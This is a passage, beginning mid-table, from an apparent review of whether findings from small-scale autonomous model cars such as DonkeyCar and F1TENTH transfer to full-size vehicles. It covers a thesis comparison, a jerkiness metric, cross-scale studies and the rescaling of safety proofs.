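| EfficientNet | EfficientNetLite | 7.22 | EfficientNet | 10.2 |
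| SSD | MobileNetSSD | 1.26 | SSD300 | 46 |

At first, the detector slowed the DonkeyCar's control loop so much that the car drove irregularly. Petrović then ran the detector separately so that the car no longer had to wait for each detection. But at 0.43 images a second, the detector would still give the car a new result only every 2.3 seconds. The comparison mostly reflects the difference in computers, since the DonkeyCar used a Raspberry Pi 4B. The detectors also differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of the hardware.

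For end-to-end driving, Petrović trained DonkeyCar's standard network on a track in a toy city. The full-size data came from another thesis, in which a Lexus RX450h drove 10 km of a rally course in both directions. The comparison uses the number of times a person had to intervene and the whiteness, which measures how jerky the commands are:

*W* = (1/*D*) Σ (*δPᵢ*/*δt*)²

Here *D* is the number of predictions, *δPᵢ* is the change in the command from one prediction to the next, and *δt* is the time between them. A smoother drive has a lower whiteness, *W*. But *W* is not dimensionless, and the formula doesn't correct for size. If the DonkeyCar and the Lexus followed the same path at equivalent speeds, the 1:16 car's commands would change four times as fast and its whiteness would be 16 times as high, so identical driving would look much rougher on the small car.

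The networks and courses also differed. Even identical scores would not show that a controller's result on a DonkeyCar predicts its result in a Lexus.

The thesis is mainly about whether a small car can perform the same tasks as a large one. In the end-to-end experiment, for example, success meant that the car learned to drive on its track. This is a reasonable test of whether a laboratory can study those tasks with a DonkeyCar, but not of whether the findings would carry over to full-size vehicles. The early version of the thesis gave the car nine ratings and was less positive about this point, stating that the car's self-driving "does not provide enough for use in larger vehicles".

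A direct test would compare the same training methods on both vehicles. A team could use five methods to train controllers for a small car and a large one, then drive both cars on tracks of the same shape, with speeds and delays scaled to each car. If results on the two cars were unrelated, the chance of the five methods ranking in the same order on both would be 1 in 120. Running the same trained networks on both cars would be harder, because the large car's sensors would have to supply images or distances that the small car's networks could use.

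### The same software on vehicles of different sizes

The cross-scale study that Lambertenghi and colleagues mention is *Towards Validation of Autonomous Vehicles Across Scales using an Integrated Digital Twin Framework* (2024), by the researchers who used AutoDRIVE for the parking trial. They worked with modular driving software in simulation and on real vehicles of different scales. However, the review places the study among 16 with no substantive evaluation and among 23 that reported no metric. If that classification is right, the study shows that one framework can serve several sizes of vehicle, but not whether performance on one predicts performance on another.

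Bechtel and colleagues' DeepPicar, a small car trained by imitation learning (also called behaviour cloning), used the same network design as a full-size car, but its network learned from small tracks. This is evidence that the design can work at both scales, but it does not show that training on a small car prepares a network for a road.

Brunner and colleagues tested R-CARLA against an F1TENTH car and a half-size gokart driving on the same track. Simulating the errors in the estimated position made the predicted lap time more accurate for the small car but less accurate for the gokart. A team that chose the simulator's settings by testing only the small car would therefore have predicted the gokart's lap time less accurately. However, this is only one comparison, it used a hand-designed controller rather than a learned one, and the vehicles differed in more than size.

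### Which conclusions travel best

Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that finding failures, comparing versions, deciding pass or fail, and estimating risk on the road each need different evidence. The evidence needed to support a conclusion from small cars likewise depends on which of these purposes it serves.

The finding that a type of failure exists carries over best to full-size vehicles, provided that its cause does not depend on size. Shiny surfaces can mislead a LiDAR on a lorry as well as one on a small car, and programs that share a processor's memory can slow one another down in any vehicle. These findings give engineers a good reason to test for the same problems at full size. They do not show that a full-size car would crash, since it may have radar or a second LiDAR that lets it avoid the crash. When a small car tips over or suffers from a delay, there is less reason to expect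 the same problem at full size, because the car's scale may itself have caused the failure.

A ranking of methods carries over to full-size vehicles if the reason for it also applies to them. Steiner and colleagues' agent overtook more often when it had trained with opponents. This plausibly holds at any size, because a controller trained without other cars has no chance to learn how to pass them. The ranking of Paluch and colleagues' controllers depended on a small computer that could not run one of them fast enough, so it might change in a car with room for a larger computer. Lap-time rankings near the limit of grip are also doubtful, because they depend on the tyres. Knowing why the best method won helps in judging a ranking, and finding out requires experiments that change one part at a time.

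Failure rates from small cars are almost no guide to failure rates in full-size vehicles. With the same car, the end-to-end network in the mixed-reality study completed every physical run in one room and none in another. If a rate can change this much between rooms, there is no basis for applying it to a vehicle with different tyres, sensors and surroundings. A rate of one crash per hundred laps also cannot be converted into crashes per kilometre of road, because a lap has its own mix of bends and obstacles.

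A safety guarantee holds only where its assumptions hold, but some proofs can be rescaled exactly to a larger vehicle. The equations in Ivanov and colleagues' hallway proofs contain lengths and times but no tyre forces, so multiplying every length by 6.2 and every time by 2.5 gives the same solutions on a larger scale. A proof for the small car then becomes a proof for a mathematical model of a car with 2.8 m between its axles, driving at 6 metres a second through a hallway 9.3 m wide. This modelled car stays at least 1.9 m from the walls if it makes a decision every 250 ms and its LiDAR readings are divided by 6.2 before they reach the network.

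Rescaling the proof to a road car needs no new computation, but the result applies only if the car's steering, motor and sensors behave as the rescaled equations describe. The result would also be of little use on an ordinary street, where lanes are too narrow to leave 1.9 m on either side. The rescaled proof would still assume that every laser pulse returns to the sensor.
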